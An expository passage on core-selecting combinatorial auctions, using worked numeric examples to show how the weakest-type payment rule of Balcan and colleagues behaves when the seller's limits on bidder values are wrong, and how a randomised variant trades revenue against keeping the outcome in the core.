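Suppose the seller believes that local 1's value is at least 4, but it is actually 3. If local 2's value is 7 and the global bidder's is 9, the weakest-type rule sets local 1's payment at 4. Balcan and colleagues exclude any bidder whose payment would exceed its value, so A goes unsold and local 2 wins B for 6. This allocation creates a value of 7 when 10 was possible, and the global bidder would have paid up to 9 for both items.

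Setting the limit too low loses less revenue than setting it too high, but it can also take the outcome out of the core. With values of 6, 7 and 9, if the seller assumes a lower limit of 3 for local 1 instead of 4, local 1 pays 3 and the total is 8. The seller loses only 1, but the global bidder can now object because its value of 9 exceeds the total. In this example, the weakest-type payments meet the core condition with equality only if the limits are exactly right.

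Some of the seller's mistakes about a bidder's values do no harm. In the earlier example where bidder 1 pays 6 for B, the seller believed that bidder 1 valued A at 7 or more. If bidder 1 actually valued A at zero and B at 10, it would still win B for 6 and be satisfied. Balcan and colleagues point out that the seller needs only a good estimate of how much total value the bidder's presence guarantees, not of which packages the bidder wants.

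One proposal for reducing the damage from limits that are too high is to choose each payment at random between the Vickrey payment and a point just below the weakest-type payment. With values of 6, 7 and 9, one version charges local 1 either 2, 3 or 3.5, with equal probability. If local 1's value were actually 3, it would still win two thirds of the time instead of never. The seller loses some revenue, since local 1 pays 2.83 on average when its value is 6, compared with 4 without randomisation.

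Balcan and colleagues designed this rule to protect value and revenue, but it does not preserve the core. In the same version, local 2 pays 3, 4 or 4.5, so the two locals never pay more than 8 in total and the outcome is always outside the core. Prasad and colleagues leave open how to design a core-selecting auction with good incentives when the seller's limits may be wrong.
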